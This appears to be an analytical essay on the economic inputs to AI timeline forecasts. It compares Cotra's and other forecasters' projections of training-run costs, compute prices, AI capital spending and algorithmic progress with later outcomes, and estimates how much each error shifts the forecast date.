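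Growth models use the total share of GDP that goes into new capital. That share changes slowly, and a modeller can learn little from it about which kinds of capital firms buy. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, US private investment in buildings, equipment and software was about 18% of GDP in both 2022 and 2025, but the five firms' share of that investment rose from about 3% to 7%.

In economic theory, firms add capital until the expected return on the last dollar just covers its cost, so the amount of AI capital they want depends on how productive they expect AI to be. Annual spending swings much more than that expectation does. Suppose firms own 100 data centres and build 20 a year to replace those that wear out. If they come to expect twice as much from AI, they may want 200. To get there in one year they would have to build 120, and after that they would need only 40 a year as replacements.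 Spending would rise sixfold and then fall by two-thirds, even if the new expectation was correct.

### Forecasts of the largest training run

Cotra's 2020 report projected that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute collected a second set of forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The entrants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on existential risks. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

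Hadshar explains that three of the questions correspond to inputs in Cotra's model. Forecasters estimated what computation for the largest AI experiment would cost, what computing on a widely used processor would cost, and how much more efficiently developers would train image classifiers. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. The table shows their median answers on spending and prices beside Cotra's original inputs.

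| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Best estimate of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $490 million (2025) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 years from 2025 | 8.4 years, 2024–2050 | About 1 year, 2023–2026 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4×10¹⁷ (2025) | 7×10¹⁷ (2024) | About 10¹⁸ (2025) |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 to 2.5 years |
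| Implied size of the largest run, FLOP | 4×10²⁶ | 2.5×10²⁵ | 5×10²⁶ |

The 2025 outcomes are for Grok 4, which xAI released that July. Epoch AI estimated its training cost at $490 million using each of two methods. The first multiplies the hours of chip time by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The second adds the cost of electricity to the share of the chips' purchase price that the training run used up.

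Cotra's figure was therefore too high by a factor of about two. The superforecasters' figure was too low by a factor of about thirteen, even after a year of growth at their own rate. Their answers for later years look worse. Doubling every 8.4 years from $35 million would put the largest run of 2050 at about $300 million, which xAI exceeded 25 years early. OpenAI had probably passed their 2024 figure before the tournament closed, since it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, though it hadn't yet announced the model.

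Many superforecasters estimated what the largest runs currently cost and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what a rich company could afford. Her method handled a sudden change in the industry's ambitions better, though it also led her to expect too much spending by 2025. In 2022 she had lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by that date. The tournament's experts were closer to her than the superforecasters were, by around an order of magnitude, but too few AI specialists answered for Hadshar to report their views separately. The slow growth in spending that the superforecasters predicted is the main reason their inputs move the median date in Cotra's model from 2050 to about 2090.

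Judged against Grok 4, the superforecasters did better than Cotra on the level of prices. xAI got about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for that model, so the superforecasters were 1.4 times too low and Cotra's 2022 revision, 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, was almost four times too high. Cotra's revision was closer, however, to Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of what the best chips offered per dollar. Hadshar found that this estimate was already better than the superforecasters' whole 90% range for 2024. The superforecasters were asked for a chip's retail price at launch, so their answers leave out the discounts that large buyers get. Some of them also used outdated data and unknowingly forecast a future price above the current one.

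Two errors in Cotra's original projection for 2025 largely cancelled out. Her spending figure was too high by a factor of two and her FLOP per dollar was too low by a factor of 2.5, so the training run she implied was only 20% smaller than Grok 4's, which used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. A model that predicts training compute correctly may still be wrong about who pays how much for it.

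### Training runs in 2026

Public data for 2026 are limited. Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the earlier trend in costs continued, which would make Cotra's projection about two years early. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) finds, using Epoch AI's data, that the record cost of a training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026.

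The size of the largest publicly known training run seems to have stalled, however. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That trend would have produced a run of 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP a year after Grok 4, but in July 2026 Grok 4's training run was still the largest publicly known.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. That many operations cost about $100 million at Grok 4's cost per operation, or about $200 million at March 2026 rental prices for H100s running at a third of their peak speed. Cotra's projection puts the largest training run of 2026 at $1.4 billion.

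The disclosure doesn't show how large the largest run was. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the limit includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more. Other developers may also have trained larger models without saying so.

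Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute are typically too high. Outside estimates rest on little evidence. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, but labelled the figure speculative and gave a probable range of 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶. It based that range largely on guesses about how much bigger Opus 4 was than earlier models. Epoch AI had also extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which now looks high, at least for Anthropic's share. Forecasts of training compute for 2026 will be scored against estimates that could be off several-fold.

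Anthropic's total spending on computing shows no such pause. The company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At close to $40 billion a year, Anthropic spends enough annually for 200 to 400 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

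Much of the money pays for serving customers, and most of the research budget goes to things other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, with about 10% of it going to the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. All three estimates have wide error bars. Each covers all of a company's released models, so the largest single run took a smaller share.

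### Capital expenditure and the analysts

Forecasts of total spending are easier to check, because listed companies publish their capital expenditure and Wall Street analysts estimate it in advance. These forecasts usually focus on the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that analysts expected growth of roughly 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025. Growth exceeded 50% in both years.

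Wachter and Wachter estimate that spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle grew 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. If analysts expected 20% growth each year, actual spending was 26% above the expected level in 2024 and 41% above it in 2025. By comparison, the worst CBO projection in the earlier table was off by 13% after ten years.

Estimates for 2026 have followed the same pattern. In the autumn of 2025, before the third-quarter results, analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend $465 billion in 2026. By December they expected $527 billion. By August 2026 the estimate had risen by half, to $794 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The final total isn't in yet.

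These analysts expected a boom to fade too soon, whereas CBO in 2001 wrongly expected one to last. In December 2025 they thought the hyperscalers' annual spending growth would slow from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026. It is usually sensible to expect exceptional growth to fade, as the regression results for national economies suggest, but this doesn't establish when it will fade. A modeller who assumed that the five firms' spending would grow 20% a year from 2023 would have projected about $260 billion for 2026, roughly a third of the current forecast.

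The three consecutive underestimates all come from one boom, so a standard correction based on them would make the forecast worse in the year the boom ends. The totals are also in current dollars, and some of the 2026 increase reflects higher memory prices rather than more computing. Anthropic's spending shows a similar effect. About half of its third-quarter spending went on short-term capacity that cost much more than the same computing under multi-year contracts, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

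### How much of GDP goes into AI

Published totals for AI investment in 2026 range from under $600 billion to $1 trillion, mostly because they count different things. Every share below is a share of US GDP, even where some of the spending takes place abroad.

| Total for 2026 | Amount | Share of US GDP | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' hyperscaler estimate | $794 billion | 2.5% | All capital expenditure by large US cloud companies, in any country, whether or not it is for AI |
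| Wachter and Wachter | $755 billion | 2.4% | The same for five named firms, including Amazon's warehouses and some leases |
| Goldman Sachs, world | About $1 trillion | About 3% | AI investment by listed and private companies in all countries |
| Goldman Sachs, United States | $581 billion | 1.8% | The part of the world total that companies invest in the United States |

Goldman Sachs counted nearly all hyperscaler spending above the 2022 level as AI investment. It then added spending by other companies, including foreign ones and private developers, and used announced projects to estimate how much of the total is in the United States. Some of these steps are hard to verify. Two cross-checks, one using the profits of companies that supply the build-out and the other using government investment and trade data, gave similar totals.

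The US figure of 1.8% of GDP is the best one to compare with earlier investment booms. Goldman Sachs expects it to reach 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, and puts the peaks of earlier build-outs of general-purpose technologies at 2% to 5%. AI investment is therefore large but not yet unusual by that standard, although estimates of the earlier peaks differ. Wachter and Wachter put the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5% of GDP at its peak, whereas Goldman Sachs said hyperscalers would need to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match it, which is 2.2% of GDP.

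If US AI investment rose from 1.8% of GDP to 5%, the top of the historical range, it would grow 2.8-fold relative to the economy, or by less than half an order of magnitude. The five firms' spending grew more than 2.8-fold between 2024 and 2026. For investment to keep growing at close to its recent rate into the 2030s, AI would have to become a larger share of the economy than any previous technology boom, or make the economy grow much faster.

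### The 1% cap

AI investment in the United States is now well above 1% of GDP, but the 1% cap in Cotra's model, about $315 billion, applies only to the computation for a single training run. Grok 4, the largest known run, cost about 0.0016% of GDP, so spending on a single run would have to grow more than 600-fold to reach the cap.

A developer is unlikely to spend 1% of GDP on a single training run while dividing its budget as developers do now. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take between 10% and 23% of the research budget. At that share, a company whose final run cost 1% of GDP would spend between 4% and 10% of GDP on computation for research. By comparison, all the companies in an earlier technology boom together invested at most about 5% of GDP.

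A rough calculation gives a lower limit. If AI investment reaches 5% of GDP, the largest developer uses a fifth of it, and a tenth of that goes to one run, the run costs 0.1% of GDP, or about $30 billion today. A fifth is generous, because OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The best defence of Cotra's figure is that a developer could concentrate its budget on one training run. A company or government that expected the run to produce transformative AI might cut back on experiments and on serving customers, and Cotra assumed that a final run could take up to half of a project's budget. But her precedents, the Manhattan and Apollo projects, were entire programmes that included years of research and construction, so they are better precedents for a national AI effort than for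 its final training run. On present evidence, her cap is about ten times too high, a much larger error than any plausible error in the GDP projection to which she tied it.

### How the boom could continue or stop

The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole for only a few more years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share will reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five.

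If each dollar buys 30% to 49% more compute every year, the industry would have to roughly triple its capital expenditure each year to keep quadrupling compute after 2027. Spending would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to around $3 trillion in 2028 and $7 trillion or more in 2029, about 6% of world output. Goldman Sachs forecasts spending of 1.4% of world output in 2028. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

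Wachter and Wachter use the spending itself to estimate how much acceleration the companies expect. They start from the claim that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with investment. If the managers know this, the amount they invest reveals what they believe. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the rise in capital expenditure from 2022 to a projected $1.09 trillion in 2027.
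2. Assume that firms at least break even on the last dollar they invest.
3. Work out how much more productive AI capital must become to justify the spending. The answer is a factor of about 2.7.
4. Add a two-year period in which each year has a 50% chance of another jump of the same size.

If neither further jump comes, AI adds about 5 percentage points to cumulative US growth by 2030 and the AI sector makes up 8% of the economy. If both come, AI adds 58 points and the sector makes up 39%. If the jumps are independent, each of these two outcomes has a one in four chance. In the model, the chance of a further jump after 2030 is about 4% a year, based on stock market valuations.

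The model gives no probability of bankruptcy, and it can't show that the spending is wise, because it assumes this at the second step. Telecommunications companies in the late 1990s also expected their investments to be profitable, and many went bankrupt. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, since none of the five firms had published guidance for that year. Timeline modellers should be especially careful not to use the result as independent support for a forecast of high spending, because the result depends on that forecast.

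Contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely in the short run but potentially more damaging. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The amount due by 2030 averages about $108 billion a year, more than the company's current annual revenue of $81 billion. Computing took 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. Even at that share, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $186 billion a year to cover the commitments. Its revenue has been growing fast enough to make that plausible. But if it fell short, the loss would spread to cloud companies, which are building data centres on the basis of such contracts. Wachter and Wachter's estimate that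 Amazon will spend $285 billion in 2027 rests partly on commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Investors could also end the boom before any customer defaults. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs thought supply bottlenecks or investors' appetite were more likely to limit the hyperscalers' spending than a shortage of cash. Investors had already begun selling shares in companies that borrowed to build while their operating profits were under pressure. By August 2026 Goldman's leading indicators, which include chip-equipment imports and GPU rental prices, were all near their highest since 2022. Such indicators may give a few months' warning, so they are little help in forecasting the 2030s.

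If spending on AI hardware stopped growing, computing power would still grow, but more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. With flat capital expenditure, sales of computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance, perhaps 30% to 49% a year, and the installed stock would keep rising as long as new chips outnumbered those wearing out. After five years, annual sales would be at most one-thirteenth of what they would have been if the current growth had continued.

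## How an error in each input moves the forecast date

If a developer has a thirteenth of the compute that a forecast expected, it is 3.7 doublings short. In Cotra's model, where effective compute doubles 1.4 times a year at first, making up that shortfall takes about 2.6 years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes just over one. The cost of an error in time therefore depends on how fast everything else is growing:

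delay in years = doublings of effective compute lost ÷ doublings gained per year

The rule follows from the core equation. Reaching a given training requirement takes a fixed number of doublings. An error that delays arrival leaves the developer some doublings short on the original forecast date. The loss is that shortfall, and the speed is the growth rate, with the error in place, at which the developer closes it. Errors that bring arrival forward work the same way in reverse.

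An error in a starting level, such as FLOP per dollar in 2025, puts the projection off by the same number of doublings whether the target is ten years away or forty. An error in a growth rate puts it off by more doublings every year, so it matters most for distant dates.

### A worked example

This example uses a training requirement that Cotra's settings meet at the start of 2060. Until spending reaches its cap in about 2042, effective compute doubles 1.4 times a year, with 0.5 doublings from spending, 0.4 from cheaper computing and 0.5 from better algorithms. After that, spending grows only as fast as GDP and adds 0.04 doublings a year, so the total falls to 0.94. By 2060 effective compute has doubled 40.9 times since 2025, with 9.4 doublings from spending, 14 from cheaper computing and 17.5 from algorithms. The requirement is therefore about 8×10³⁸ FLOP, towards the top of Cotra's range.

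If GDP grows 2% a year instead of 3%, nothing changes until spending reaches the cap. By 2060 the cap is 29% lower, which reduces effective compute by 0.49 doublings. Effective compute is then growing by 0.93 doublings a year, so the forecast date is about half a year later.

The table shows the same calculation for other errors and for a nearer target, which is reached in 2040 under the same settings. A plus sign means the target is reached later.

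| Change to Cotra's inputs | Shift for the 2040 target, years | Shift for the 2060 target, years |
|---|---|---|
| GDP grows 2% a year, not 3% | 0 | +0.5 |
| Spending cap is 2% of GDP, not 1% | 0 | −1.1 |
| Spending cap is 0.1% of GDP | +2.4 | +3.5 |
| Spending doubles every 4 years, not 2 | +3.3 | +0.6 |
| Price of computation halves every 3.5 years, not 2.5 | +1.3 | +4.8 |
| Price of computation halves every 1.7 years | −1.8 | −5.8 |
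| Algorithms improve threefold a year, not 1.41-fold | −6.5 | −18.5 |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | −9.0 | −23.3 |

Errors in projected GDP hardly move the forecast date. If the spending cap were off by 23%, as much as the error from extending CBO's January 2001 projection, the 2060 date would move by about four months. Replacing US GDP with Goldman's 2007 projection for China would move it by eleven months. The share of GDP that a developer will spend on one training run matters more. If the cap is ten times too high, as current budgets suggest, the 2060 date moves three and a half years later.

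The speed of spending growth matters more for the nearer target. If spending doubles only every four years, it is still far below the cap in 2040. By 2060 it reaches about $430 billion, not far below that year's cap of $675 billion, so the slow start hardly matters.

Faster algorithmic progress also reduces the effect of every other error. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the 2060 target arrives in mid-2041, before spending reaches the cap, so GDP has no effect. An error in the price trend that would otherwise move the date by nearly five years moves it by less than ten months.

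### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is a limit on how far algorithms can improve. Reaching the 2060 target by 2041 requires them to become almost eight orders of magnitude more efficient, whereas Cotra allowed about five for her highest anchor. If five were the limit, algorithms improving threefold a year would reach it by about 2035. The remaining progress would have to come from cheaper hardware and higher spending, and the target would arrive in about 2062, the same date as with slow algorithmic progress under that limit. The result for the nearer target is more robust because it requires only about four orders of magnitude.

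The example also treats the inputs as independent, but a rush of spending can raise the price of chips, as happened in the memory shortage. It assumes that AI doesn't speed up research, and it uses a single requirement where Cotra used a spread of them. Its forecast date is when someone can afford the training run. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that up to four more years could pass before developers engineer and train such a model and it transforms the economy. That is longer than the delay from any plausible error in GDP.

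### What went wrong in the earlier models

Nobody can check the models' forecast dates yet, but two reviewers have compared the models' inputs with recent trends. One of them, John Crox, updated Davidson's model in 2025. With its original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year and AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. In Epoch AI's data, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold. Changing only these growth rates in the model moved full automation to late 2034.

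Crox then changed an input that has little to do with economics. He assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the compute requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP. That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and his average across optimistic and pessimistic assumptions was about 2030.

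The delay rule predicts one of these results well. A 5,000-fold cut in the requirement is 12.3 doublings, and at 2.5-fold growth a year the rule gives a saving of about nine years, compared with eight in Davidson's model. The rule is less accurate for the new growth trends. Under the rule, they should have brought the date forward to about 2029. Crox entered the trends cautiously, and Davidson's model limits the share of the world's computing that can go into training. Together, these probably explain much of the difference. Such limits matter more when growth is fast enough to reach them early.

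Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, which draws on Crox's work, attributes most of the forecast error to algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed progress of about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Their assumptions about spending and hardware prices were fairly close.

Alexander's baseline differs from Crox's. He writes that the earlier models projected 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, when the actual growth was 10.7-fold. But he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth of physical compute, before any algorithmic gain, so he may have used the same number twice. Davidson's settings support the lower baseline, with physical compute roughly doubling each year and algorithms improving by about a quarter, which gives 2.5-fold growth. Cotra's settings from 2025 give 2.64-fold growth.

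Measured in doublings, algorithms account for about three-fifths of the error if the models forecast 2.5-fold growth and about three-quarters if they forecast 3.6-fold growth. Alexander's diagnosis holds either way, though physical compute contributed more to the error than he suggests. He also credits the new trends with moving Davidson's date to 2030, but the trends alone moved it only to late 2034, and lowering the requirement moved it the rest of the way.

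### Why Cotra's algorithmic rate was too low

Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image classifiers. The best model of 2019 matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, with 44 times less computation. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra also had a summary of progress in six older fields of computing, where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

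She then lowered the rate. In a passage of her report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she gave two sensible reasons to expect slower progress. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet do that for transformative AI, and such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Alexander points to later research that suggests the opposite. The measured speed varies by a factor of ten between tasks, and progress is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

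Using the 16-month figure without adjustment would have brought the 2060 target forward by about seven years. Her adjustment therefore accounts for around two-fifths of the 18.5-year difference between her rate and a threefold one. The rest comes from the image-classifier data.

Other forecasters also expected progress slower than threefold a year. About two years after Cotra's report, Hobbhahn argued for faster progress than she had, but his best guess was a doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years. The superforecasters' median answer in 2022 implied a doubling every 1.6 years. Both forecasts amount to at most 1.7-fold a year. When several forecasters share an error, it is hard to catch by comparing their forecasts.

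### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the current rate of algorithmic progress differ by far more than any pair of GDP projections. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or nearly threefold progress a year, with a range of roughly 2 to 22 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, compares this with two other estimates, of 6 and 7½ months. The agreement is encouraging, but one of the two is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

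Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and different colleagues, puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that never took the same tests. It then uses training compute data to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year.

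The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. It finds that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so later models could match them with far less. The catch-up rate helps predict how soon smaller developers can copy a system, but it's a poor guide to when the leader will first build one, which is the date that most timeline models estimate.

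Small experiments give a much lower figure. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

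| Estimate | Improvement per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | Judgement, from image classifiers |
| Patel and Han | About 1.9-fold | Small models with public methods and data, 2019–2025 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | About 3-fold | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6-fold | Capability of leading models |
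| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 |

Estimates differ partly because some leave out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As an example of the progress this omits, Kaplan says that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. He concludes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

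The rate of algorithmic progress may also be rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that, across 13 OpenAI models, errors in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. OpenAI measured these errors on its own code. Broader measures of capability have not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so a modeller shouldn't multiply the algorithmic rate by seven.

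This disagreement matters less for near dates than it seems. Going from threefold to sixfold progress brings the 2060 target forward by another five years and the 2040 target by another two and a half. Once progress is fast, the remaining wait is too short for a further increase to save much time.

### When money or power limits compute

Economic inputs become much more important if algorithms improve only as fast as compute grows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker work out this case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast METR's time horizon, and their argument has four steps:

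1. The time horizon depends on effective training compute. Its growth rate is therefore some constant times the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Steady algorithmic progress therefore requires experimental compute to keep growing. In the long run, algorithms grow at about 0.95 times the rate of experimental compute.
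3. Developers divide their research compute between experiments and training in roughly constant proportions, so both grow at the same rate.
4. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in research compute. If one halves, so does the other.

A slowdown in growth delays later milestones more than earlier ones. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached in 2029 arrives one year late, and one due in 2035 arrives seven years late.

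Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. The slowdown moves the forecast date for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, it delays the forecast by seven years, because AI is further from that milestone when the slowdown begins.

They tested part of the argument on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the methods are nearly identical and only the compute differs, so any gain in the time horizon should come from compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had balanced model size and training data. The curve flattened a little at the top, and if the flattening is real, a week-long time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of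 two.

The test supports the first step but doesn't address the second, which most of the economic argument depends on. The other evidence is that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Many things at AI companies grew steadily over those years, including staff, so the two trends can't show that one caused the other.

The model assumes that the time horizon doubles every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated estimates, reports a doubling about every three and a half months for recent models. At that rate, AI systems would be able to complete month-long tasks around 2027, before the projected slowdown, and the four-year delay would disappear. The slowdown could still delay later milestones. METR's measurements are also becoming less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving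 rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Does spending buy algorithmic progress?

Algorithmic progress depends partly on spending, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. The worked example leaves this out by treating algorithms as improving independently of spending. A model that counts only the cost of the final training run also misses this effect, because most of a developer's research compute goes to such tests and other work outside final runs.

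Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With a quarter of the expected research compute and the same labour, including work done by AI, progress would be about 46% slower. According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of the company's recent research acceleration to AI. He argues that more productive researchers also gave Anthropic a reason to buy more compute, and that counting this purchase separately cuts AI's share to less than half. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

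Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress. In that version, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute in their formula still raises capability directly, through larger training runs. But they assume that AI labour cannot keep algorithms improving quickly without more compute.

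Algorithmic progress may depend on compute in a second way, because some improvements work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A developer trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3×10²⁵ the next. Matching the second model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. At the first year's scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. In this example, about a quarter of the measured progress, counted in doublings, would vanish if training runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the real effect is small when companies compare models only a few months apart. It could be larger over many years, and it may be one reason Patel and Han's small experiments show such slow progress.

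If spending stalls, the forecast date depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Suppose a target requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold. Reaching it takes about four years. If spending stops growing and compute increases only through falling prices, at Cotra's rate, it takes about seven years if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and eighteen if their progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

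Under the same assumption, algorithms in Cotra's model always gain 0.5 doublings for every 0.9 doublings of physical compute, as they already do before spending reaches its cap. The 2060 target then slips to 2066 even with no error in the economic inputs, because algorithmic progress slows along with spending growth. The table shows how much further each error delays the target.

| Error | Delay with independent algorithms, years | Delay with algorithms tied to compute, years |
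|---|---|---|
| GDP grows 2% a year, not 3% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Spending cap is 0.1% of GDP, not 1% | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Price of computation halves every 3.5 years, not 2.5 | 4.8 | 14.5 |

The second column is close to an upper limit on the shift, since researchers and AI labour would probably keep finding some improvements without more compute. Even in that column, a one-point error in GDP growth for 35 years moves the forecast date by less than a year and a half. The price of computing and the share of GDP that developers will spend matter several times as much.

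## Turning past errors into ranges

Cotra's model gives a probability for each date, but almost all the spread comes from the training requirement. GDP growth, the price of computation and spending growth each follow a single path. Marius Hobbhahn criticised the model for fixing such important inputs, and METR's 2026 model still has one fixed path for compute. A modeller can instead draw each growth rate from a range, run the model thousands of times and report the spread of dates. The difficulty is deciding how wide each range should be.

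CBO's seven ten-year projections had a typical error of 0.9 percentage points a year. A modeller who starts from CBO's current projection of 1.8% could use a range of 0.9% to 2.7% for the next decade, and expect growth to fall inside it about two-thirds of the time. CBO has no comparable record for 25-year projections, so economists test simple statistical rules on much older data.

### Why a longer horizon doesn't remove the uncertainty

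The simplest rule treats each year's growth as a fixed average plus a random surprise. The forecast is the past average, and its typical error for average growth over the next *h* years is

typical error = *s* × √(1/*h* + 1/*T*)

where *s* is the size of a typical yearly surprise and *T* is the number of years of past data. The 1/*h* part shrinks as the horizon lengthens, because good and bad years cancel out. The 1/*T* part stays, because the forecaster has only *T* years from which to estimate the true average. US growth per person since the Second World War has had yearly surprises of about 2.4 points. With 68 years of data, the typical error is 0.8 points at ten years, 0.6 at 25 and 0.4 at 75, and it never falls below 0.3.

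This rule also assumes that the true average never changes. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, drop that assumption. Their method has four steps:

1. They summarise US growth from 1947 to 2014 by its average and twelve slow waves. The fastest wave takes about 11 years to complete a cycle, so most booms and recessions drop out.
2. The sizes of the waves show how much growth has drifted from one decade to the next.
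3. They calculate a range for each of many degrees of persistence. At one extreme, fast growth follows a bad decade and makes up the loss. At the other, average growth wanders and never returns. They combine these ranges, giving more weight to the degrees of persistence that fit the waves better.
4. They widen the result where necessary, so that it should contain the outcome as often as intended under any pattern of persistence they consider.

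The third step matters because 68 years of data aren't enough to determine how persistent growth is. Mild catch-up and mild persistence both fit the US record reasonably well. The table gives the ranges that should contain average growth in US output per person 67% of the time.

| Years ahead | Before widening, % a year | After widening, % a year | Using data from 1901, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
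| 10 | 1.1 to 3.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 | 0.2 to 4.5 |
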